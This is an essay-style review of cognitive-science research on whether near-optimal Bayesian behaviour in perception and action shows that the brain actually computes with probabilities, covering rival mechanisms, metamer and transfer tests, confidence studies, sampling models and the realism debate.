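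Passing that check still doesn't rule out a non-Bayesian observer who gives similar answers. Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, propose testing for one directly by fitting models with and without Bayes' rule to the same data. They suggest a tilt task with four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast. The task is simple enough that only a few models are plausible, and Xue and Rahnev expect its 64 conditions to distinguish them.

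## Does Bayes-like behaviour show that the brain computes probabilities?

Xue and Rahnev propose comparing models with and without Bayes' rule. There are many non-Bayesian models to choose from, and ordinary mechanisms can give the same answers as an ideal observer without using probabilities at any point.

### Other routes to the same answers

Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, describe a task in which people sort bars into two equally common categories. Bars in category A average 10 cm and bars in category B average 12 cm, both with an SD of 1 cm. An ideal observer computes the posterior for each bar and chooses the likelier category, so it says "B" whenever the bar is longer than 11 cm. Someone who has only learned to say "B" above 11 cm gives the same answers. The two strategies can be told apart only when the task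 changes. For example, if A bars become three times as common as B bars, the best cut-off moves to about 11.55 cm. A person who computes posteriors can switch to it on hearing the new proportions, while a person with a learned cut-off has to find it by making mistakes.

Trial and error can also teach a learner to combine information from different senses. *Bayesian Cue Integration as a Developmental Outcome of Reward Mediated Learning* simulated a learner that received noisy visual and auditory signals from the same source and earned rewards for turning toward it. After 100,000 attempts, the learner's errors had almost the same distribution as an ideal observer's, without it being given a formula for combining the signals. A child who turned toward a sight or sound every ten seconds would make that many attempts in about three weeks of waking life.

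A circuit with a few fixed settings can produce Bayes-like timing. *A neural circuit model for human sensorimotor timing* describes a circuit that starts at a chosen pace and adjusts it as beats arrive. In a simplified version, the default interval is 800 ms and the circuit corrects half of the error after each beat. If the true interval is 1,000 ms, its estimate is 900 ms after one interval and 950 ms after two. A Bayesian observer whose prior is centred on 800 ms and is as precise as one measurement would estimate 900 ms and then 933 ms. Both estimates start too close to the average and improve with more evidence, but the circuit keeps no record of how widely the intervals vary.

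The most surprising rival comes from research on depth. The texture of a surface is one clue to its depth, and the slight difference between the two eyes' images (disparity) is another. *Perceiving depth from texture and disparity cues* argues that the brain doesn't weight these clues by their reliability. It adds their signals like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so a signal of 3 from texture and a signal of 4 from disparity make a combined signal of 5. If the noise in comparing two objects is the same however strong the signal, a stronger signal gives a lower threshold. Because the squares of the signals add,

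1 / combined threshold² = 1 / texture threshold² + 1 / disparity threshold²

Ernst and Banks tested this formula for sight and touch. The triangle rule also predicts nearly the same matches. For a bar that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, with a weight of 0.82 on sight, the Bayesian match is 56.9 mm and the triangle rule gives 57.0 mm. The theory is about depth rather than touch, but the arithmetic shows that a good fit to both thresholds and matches may not identify the mechanism that produced them.

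If people average two clues to depth, the depth they see with both should lie between the depths they see with each alone. The triangle rule instead predicts that they see more depth with both clues than with either alone, and the experiments found that they did. A Bayesian model can also explain this result if people expect surfaces to be flat and rely less on that expectation as the evidence improves. The experiments also found that people misjudge depth from a single clue, which contradicts the usual assumption that each clue is accurate on average.

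### A network trained only on right answers

In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) trained simple artificial neural networks on nine laboratory tasks, including combining two cues, searching a display, and judging whether two signals share a source. Each network received the simulated activity of noisy sensory neurons. After each trial, they gave it the true value or the correct category, but never a probability. The networks came close to the ideal observer on all nine tasks. Models that ignored how reliable each input was did much worse on the tasks where reliability mattered, so the networks must have taken reliability into account.

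They also performed well in conditions they hadn't practised. In one test, a network was trained on just 50 examples, in which the two cues were always equally reliable, either both fairly weak or both strong. Orhan and Ma then gave it unequally reliable cues, with the ratio of their reliabilities varying 25-fold. The network gave more weight to the more reliable cue, and its typical error was only 10.9% above the ideal. Ernst and Banks's participants also adjusted immediately to changes in reliability, so this ability doesn't rule out the possibility that they relied on a network that had learned from its errors.

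Such a network is less clearly an alternative to the process claim. Orhan and Ma trained a network on two cues, froze its middle layer, and connected that layer to a larger network that also received a third cue. To weight the third cue properly, the larger network needed a measure of how uncertain the estimate from the first two was, which only the frozen layer could supply. The larger network did nearly as well as the ideal observer, so the original network had encoded its uncertainty, although its training rewarded only good estimates.

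Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?*, say that neural activity represents a probability distribution if one can be mapped to the other and later computations treat the activity according to the rules of probability. The frozen layer partly meets this definition. So a brain could represent uncertainty without a general procedure for multiplying priors by likelihoods.

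Orhan and Ma say their test was limited. The networks generalised partly because the right weights in cue combination depend only on the ratio of the cues' reliabilities, so strengthening both cues by the same factor leaves the weights unchanged. The networks also never had to replace one prior with another, a task on which a brain that stores the prior separately should have an advantage.

### Changing the prior and the payoffs together

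Anna and Ben always open the same box despite having different priors and different losses, which shows why it is hard to measure a prior from behaviour. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) used this ambiguity as the basis for a test in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*. They borrowed the word "metamers" from the study of colour, where it means lights that look the same but have different physical compositions. Two prior–cost pairs are metamers if the same response rule is best for both.

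An experiment can test whether people store a prior and a loss function or just a response rule by switching them from one pair of prior and loss function to the other. The same rule is best for both pairs, so someone who learned it by trial and error has no reason to change it, but someone who stores a prior and a loss function has to relearn both. Unless they learn both at the same pace, their answers will be wrong for a while.

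The hidden object lies 1 cm to the right of a mark on average, with an SD of 0.5 cm, and a glimpse of it is equally precise. If errors in either direction are penalised equally, the best answer is half the reading plus 0.5 cm. If the experimenter then moves the average to 0.6 cm and penalises each millimetre of undershooting 2.5 times as much as each millimetre of overshooting, the first change moves the best answer closer to the mark and the second moves it back by the same amount, leaving the best answer unchanged. The table shows what people would say after a reading of 2 cm.

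| What the person has learned since the switch | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 cm |
| The new costs only | 1.7 cm |
| The new prior only | 1.3 cm |
| Both | 1.5 cm |

Sohn and Jazayeri applied the test to two tasks in which researchers had explained people's behaviour as Bayesian. In one, people reproduced time intervals. In the other, visuomotor rotation, they had to compensate for a cursor that moved at an angle to their hand. The results supported separate internal models of the prior and the costs in the timing task, but not in the rotation task.

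The timing result is important because people in the earlier timing experiments could see how accurate they were, so they might have just learned a curve. The rotation result makes it more plausible that a learned rule explains at least some other findings about reaching, such as Körding and Wolpert's experiment with the two-humped distribution, where people saw their final error on every trial.

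Neither result is conclusive. People who learned the new prior and the new costs at the same pace would look as though they were following a fixed rule. A trial-and-error learner might also start experimenting whenever the feedback looks different, and so make temporary errors without having a prior. Those errors should have no consistent direction, whereas a person who learns the new costs first should overshoot in the example above. An independent estimate of whether people learn priors or costs faster would help.

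### Transferring what was learned

In 2009, Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian showed that a system very unlike a Bayesian one could combine cues almost perfectly. They proposed testing whether people can transfer what they have learned to new combinations. If the brain computes with probabilities, someone who has learned a prior from sharp glimpses, and knows how blurry another kind of glimpse is, should be able to combine the two without practice. Someone who relies on a stored table of responses would have no entry for the new combination.

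Kiryakova and colleagues ran such a test in 2020. People used a cluster of dots as a clue to the position of a hidden target, which was drawn from one of two distributions. After three of the five blocks, the researchers introduced a cluster that was more spread out than any before. People should have relied on it less than on the medium cluster, but they did not do so significantly. In a further experiment, the researchers told people that the two distributions differed in how variable they were. These people gave the new cluster less weight, though they were still far from the ideal. A person with a working Bayesian process could fail in this way by misjudging how unreliable the new cluster was, but the process would then be of little use in the situations where it should outperform a lookup table.

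Other results better support the idea that the brain computes probabilities. People usually assume that light comes from above, which affects whether a shaded patch looks like a bump or a dent. In 2004 Adams, Graf and Ernst changed this assumption by letting people touch the shapes they were looking at, and the change carried over to a different task. In 2009 Beierholm, Quartz and Shams greatly changed the reliability of the stimuli in a task with sights and sounds, but the priors they estimated from people's answers stayed the same. We would expect this if the brain stores the prior separately from the likelihood, but would have no reason to expect it if the brain had learned a single mapping from signals to answers.

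Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, tested whether people use the same prior in two quite different tasks. People judged how familiar faces looked and, separately, which of several faces was the odd one out. The researchers used each set of answers to estimate the person's prior over faces, meaning which faces they expect to see. The priors differed greatly between people, but each person's two priors agreed. The prior estimated from one task also predicted the person's answers about new faces in the other.

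Practice at judging familiarity can't have taught people a table of responses for picking the odd one out, so they must have used some knowledge common to both tasks. That knowledge needn't be a probability distribution, because people could judge both familiarity and similarity from a collection of remembered faces, which would also be denser in some regions of the map than in others. The experiment is better evidence that people used the same knowledge in both tasks than that they applied Bayes' rule to it.

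People can also keep several such models and choose the appropriate one. In *Tracking the contribution of inductive bias to individualised internal models*, 25 people responded to one pattern of stimuli for eight days and to a new pattern on the ninth. On the tenth day the two patterns alternated. The researchers had estimated one internal model per person from response times on the eighth day and another from the ninth, and each model predicted response times better in the blocks with its own pattern than in the others. These people were more flexible than those who merged two sets of time intervals, although their task stayed the same.

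When the payoffs change, people adapt only sometimes. *Trial-to-Trial Reoptimization of Motor Behavior Due to Changes in Task Demands* reports an experiment that varied the width of a target and disturbed people's arms as they reached for it. The best correction depends on the width, because a wide target leaves more room for error. The width on one trial had no effect on the next, and a long series of trials with one width left no after-effect, so gradual learning from errors is a poor explanation of the adjustments people made. But some people failed to adjust even though the best response was within their abilities, which is hard to explain if the brain recalculates the best action each time.

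Expectations that shape one kind of answer may also not carry over to another. In experiments on whether an image had moved during an eye movement, people and monkeys combined their expectations with the evidence in a Bayesian way when they gave a continuous estimate. When they only had to say whether the image had moved, they used their expectations less as the image got noisier, the opposite of what Bayes' rule requires. A model that learns which responses go with which signals could explain this.

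### Following one source at a time

Steeve Laquitaine and Justin Gardner proposed in 2018 that people switch between their expectations and the evidence, and only appear to combine the two. Participants estimated the direction in which dots were moving, or the tilt of a pattern. The researchers varied how clear the stimulus was and how narrowly the directions or tilts clustered around a typical value. The average and spread of people's estimates closely matched those of a Bayesian observer. But the individual estimates often fell into two groups, one near the typical value and one near the actual direction or tilt, whereas a Bayesian observer's estimates would form a single group in between. A switching model explained the data better than the standard Bayesian observer and several variants.

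In the hidden-object example, a Bayesian observer who expects 1 cm and sees 2 cm answers 1.5 cm if the expectation and the glimpse are equally precise. Someone who follows the expectation on half the trials and the glimpse on the other half also averages 1.5 cm, but never gives that answer on any single trial. Their typical error is 0.5 cm, the same as from using only one source, compared with 0.35 cm for the Bayesian observer.

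Averages can hide switching between sources of information, which is a more serious problem than the one Duffy and colleagues raised about Körding and Wolpert's experiment. The slopes in that experiment were about a third for the clear dot and over two thirds for the wide cloud. People who combined what they saw with what they expected would produce these slopes, but so would people who relied on the expectation alone on those fractions of trials and on what they saw on the rest. Researchers can tell the two apart only by looking at how the individual answers are distributed. Ernst and Banks's experiment is less open to this objection because its thresholds gave some evidence against switching.

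In Laquitaine and Gardner's switching model, people rely on either the evidence or their expectation, and they choose the evidence more often when it is strong compared with the expectation. They must therefore have some idea of how reliable each one is, even if they never multiply a prior by a likelihood.

### Confidence

A person who has computed a posterior knows how likely their answer is to be right. Asking people how confident they are should therefore reveal more about whether they compute probabilities than asking for the answer alone.

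William Adler and Wei Ji Ma tested this in 2018. In one of their tasks, people sorted tilted stimuli into two categories that had the same average tilt but differed in spread. Suppose both categories are centred on vertical and equally common, with SDs of 3° and 12°. With a sensory noise SD of 2°, an ideal observer should choose the wide category when a stimulus appears to be tilted more than 5.9° from vertical. If the noise SD is 10°, the cut-off should be 12.6°, because many stimuli from the narrow category will look more tilted than they are. The tilts that justify high confidence should also shift by calculable amounts.

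People's confidence depended on how noisy the stimulus was, but not quite as the formula requires. Simple rules, in which the cut-offs changed with the noise along a straight line or a simple curve, fitted better than the Bayesian model. This held when Adler and Ma changed the task or the way of measuring fit, and when they gave the Bayesian model extra flexibility. So people had access to their own uncertainty, as the process claim requires, but used it in a non-Bayesian way.

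Confidence should also reflect the prior. If the evidence favours clockwise by two to one and clockwise stimuli are three times as common, an ideal observer is 86% sure, whereas someone who considers only the evidence is 67% sure. *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which people's confidence did not seem to reflect the prior. This shouldn't happen if the brain uses one posterior for everything, but people may work out confidence by a separate, cruder process after they decide.

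Jiwon Yeon and Dobromir Rahnev tested whether people represent a full posterior distribution. People saw an array of symbols in several colours and reported which colour was the most common. On some trials, the researchers named two of the colours only after the array had disappeared, and people had to choose between them. Someone who had kept a probability for every colour could compare those two. People did worse than that, roughly as if they had kept only the most likely colour and a sense of how strongly it stood out. Rahnev cites this work against the central claim that the brain computes with full probability distributions.

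### When exact inference is out of reach

The brain can't do exact Bayesian inference on most problems outside the laboratory. Haefner and colleagues note that exact inference is intractable in general, meaning that the amount of calculation grows unmanageably with the size of the problem. For example, a scene with 30 features, each present or absent, has about a billion possible states, and every extra feature doubles the number.

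Rahnev considers a task as simple as judging the tilt of a bar. The brain's response also depends on the bar's colour and size, the lighting, and the person's attention and arousal, among dozens of other things. To find the probability of each tilt, a Bayesian brain would have to average over all their possible values. With 20 such variables and ten values for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about 3,000 years to check at a billion per second. The brain would also have to learn beforehand which stimuli are possible and how each one affects its neurons.

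These numbers are worst cases. When all the uncertainties follow bell curves, a short formula gives the answer, and Orhan and Ma's networks learned to allow for variations in signal strength without listing them. As the input grew, they needed fewer extra neurons than earlier, hand-designed networks did. But the laboratory tasks have only a few unknowns. For anything complicated, the process claim has to be that the brain approximates Bayesian inference, and its proponents need to specify the approximation.

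An observer could choose an answer by comparing only the most probable state for each one. Suppose the posterior gives 30% to a single state in which the answer is "A", and 10% to each of seven states in which it is "B". This observer chooses "A", whereas a full Bayesian observer adds up the seven states and chooses "B" with 70% confidence. Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) tested observers of the first kind on five categorisation tasks. These observers explained people's choices better than the full Bayesian observer on two tasks, about equally well on two, and much worse on one. Observers that drew random samples also explained choices better than the Bayesian observer, but on a different set of tasks.

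### Thinking with samples

Sampling is the best-developed approximation to Bayesian inference. In 2016 Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed that the brain draws examples from the posterior without calculating or storing probabilities. The results would match Bayes' rule if the brain drew unlimited samples, but would contain characteristic errors if it drew only a few.

Probability matching, in which people choose each option about as often as it is likely to be correct, is the simplest behavioural evidence that the brain samples from a posterior. Acting on a single sample produces this pattern. The textbook *Bayesian models of perception and action* lists sampling from the posterior as an alternative to choosing the action with the highest expected utility. But matching is weak evidence for sampling, because the simple network that Bowers and Davis prefer also produces it.

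Sampling also predicts how much a person's answers should vary. With the blurry glimpse, the posterior has a variance of 0.2 square centimetres. Someone who always reports the posterior mean will vary by an SD of 0.2 cm over repeated showings of the same object, because the noise in the glimpse gets a weight of only a fifth. Someone who reports a single sample from the posterior will vary by an SD of 0.49 cm. A similar argument suggests that a second guess should contain new information. Ed Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that the average of two guesses by one person was more accurate than either guess, especially when the person made them three weeks apart.

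The errors in stated probabilities are more specific. In a version that Zhu, Sanborn and Chater published in 2020, people count how many of their samples fit a description, and then correct for having few samples by moving the result toward 50%. Suppose someone draws three samples and adds one imaginary case for and one against. Their average estimate is

0.2 + 0.6 × true probability

For Edwards's bags of chips, where the correct answer is 0.97, the formula gives 0.78, which is within the range of most people's answers. With ten samples it would give 0.89, so the match depends on the number of samples. The next table applies the same formula to the weather on a randomly chosen day.

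| Description | Probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Rainy | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Cold and rainy | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Cold and dry | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Cold or rainy, or both | 0.6 | 0.56 |

Cold days are either rainy or dry, so the estimates for "cold and rainy" and "cold and dry" should add up to 0.50. They add up to 0.70, because the correction toward 50% raises both. Psychologists have often found that people judge an event more likely when it is divided into parts (the unpacking effect).

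In another combination, the errors cancel. In probability theory, the chances of "cold" and "rainy" must have the same sum as those of "cold and rainy" and "cold or rainy". Here both pairs of estimates total 0.88, though three of the four estimates are wrong. In 2014 Fintan Costello and Paul Watts asked people about such weather events and found that the two totals were about equal on average, while the estimates for the parts of a divided event added up to too much.

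### Are approximations easier to refute?

For a single judgement, exact Bayes is easier to refute than a sampling model. When Edwards told people what was in the bags, exact Bayes allowed only one answer, a probability of 0.97. A sampling model allows many answers, depending on the number of samples and how strongly people correct toward 50%. Researchers proposed sampling models partly because exact Bayes had already failed, and a modeller can choose the number of samples after seeing the data, just as critics complain that modellers choose priors. The experiments with card puzzles and rows of dots don't determine the number of samples either. Acerbi and colleagues ruled out choices based on one sample, but people could still have used several.

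Sampling models have much less freedom to fit patterns across several judgements. The prediction that the errors cancel in the weather example doesn't depend on what the person thinks about the weather, how many samples they draw, or how much they correct their estimates, as long as they do the same for every question. It is one of the few predictions about Bayesian minds that can be tested without knowing people's beliefs, because assuming a different prior couldn't make the model fit if the errors didn't cancel.

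Bayesian sampling isn't the only theory that predicts this cancellation. Costello and Watts derived it from a theory in which people count remembered events and sometimes miscount them. To tell the two theories apart, researchers need questions on which their predictions differ, or direct evidence that the samples come from a posterior that changes by the right amount with new evidence. The proposal that people recall only two films when predicting box-office takings raises a similar problem, since memory could provide the samples without any inference.

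### Looking for probabilities in neurons

Recordings from the brain have not settled the question. Haefner and colleagues brought together supporters of three theories of how neurons encode a distribution: through the overall pattern of activity in a population, through the averages of many functions of the uncertain quantity, or through activity that moves from one sample to the next. They found no consensus and few studies that compare the codes directly. A researcher can apply Bayes' rule to signals from the eye, so information about probabilities is already present there, but it counts as a representation only if the brain uses it. Pohl, Meyniel and Ma (2026) likewise discuss whether a neural response makes information available to other cognitive processes. *Bayesian Computation through Cortical Latent Dynamics* (Sohn, Narain and colleagues, 2019) reports that expectations about time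 intervals warp activity in the frontal cortex in a way that would produce the Bayesian bias, but a learned response curve could produce the same activity. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (Kuo and Walker, 2026) shows that the usual experiments, which use only one prior, can't reveal whether early sensory areas encode the likelihood or the posterior. It suggests recording responses to the same stimuli under two different priors. Lengyel (2025) proposes a neural version of metamers, in which different stimuli that lead to the same posterior under a model should produce the same activity.

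### Realists and their critics

Philosophers disagree about what to conclude when a Bayesian model predicts behaviour well. Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès argued in 2012 that such models are "useful instruments, heuristic devices, or tools we employ to predict observable phenomena" (quoted by Zednik and Jäkel). On this view, a model can summarise the data on sight and touch even if nothing in the brain corresponds to its parts.

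Michael Rescorla defends the opposite position, realism about the models' priors and likelihoods. A realist can explain transfer simply. If touching shaded objects changes a person's expectation about where light comes from, and the brain uses that expectation in more than one task, judgements in all of those tasks should change. Someone who treats the prior only as a tool for describing each task separately has no reason to expect this. The argument is good where transfer occurs, as in the experiments on light from above and on faces, though it supports the claim that the brain stores an expectation more than the claim that it applies Bayes' rule. Where transfer fails, the same argument counts against realism.

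In *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018) criticise a different argument, made by many Bayesians, that the brain must work with probabilities because it faces uncertainty all the time. There are other ways of representing uncertainty. If the lamp in the box example works 60% of the time and points at random the rest of the time, it is right on 80% of trials. If the boxes are equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian who sees the lamp point to A gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. In the Dempster–Shafer framework, an alternative to standard probability theory, an observer can assign 0.6 to A and leave the other 0.4 uncommitted between the boxes. Colombo and colleagues also discuss imprecise probabilities, among other systems, and argue that the Bayesian approach is not simpler, more unifying or more rational than these.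 They think it is popular partly because statistics and machine learning offer so many tools for it, and they recommend agnosticism about whether the brain computes probabilities.

The fact that the brain handles uncertainty doesn't by itself show that it uses Bayesian inference. This objection has less force against experiments that test quantitative predictions, like Ernst and Banks's, unless a rival framework also predicts how much weight sight should get. The triangle rule for depth makes such a prediction, and it threatens realism, the view that the brain really computes probabilities, more than the mere existence of other formal systems does.

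Rahnev asks for evidence of the parts of a Bayesian computation and doesn't accept near-optimal behaviour as a substitute. Among behavioural studies, the experiments with metamers and transfer come closest to providing that evidence. They can show that a person stores an expectation separately from the penalties for errors or the quality of the evidence, but not that the brain multiplies the expectation by the evidence rather than switching between the two. Showing that requires an analysis of individual answers.

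Zednik and Jäkel treat the Bayesian approach as a research strategy in which researchers start with an ideal observer, adjust it until it describes behaviour, and use it to generate testable hypotheses about the mechanism. They admit that there are no agreed standards for choosing the adjustments. But adjustments that fit the same behaviour may imply different mechanisms, so researchers can choose between them by testing those mechanisms. For example, someone sorting bars might answer "A" too often because they expect more A bars, or because they are left-handed and the left button means "A". Swapping the buttons would separate these explanations, since a preference for the left button would then lead to too many B answers.

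Zednik and Jäkel doubt that the strategy will end in a single Bayesian mechanism. They expect it to reveal a mix of processes, such as a simple cut-off for some perceptual decisions and sampling for learning categories. In Sohn and Jazayeri's experiments, people seemed to track priors and costs when timing an interval but not when correcting a reach, which is an early sign that Zednik and Jäkel may be right.
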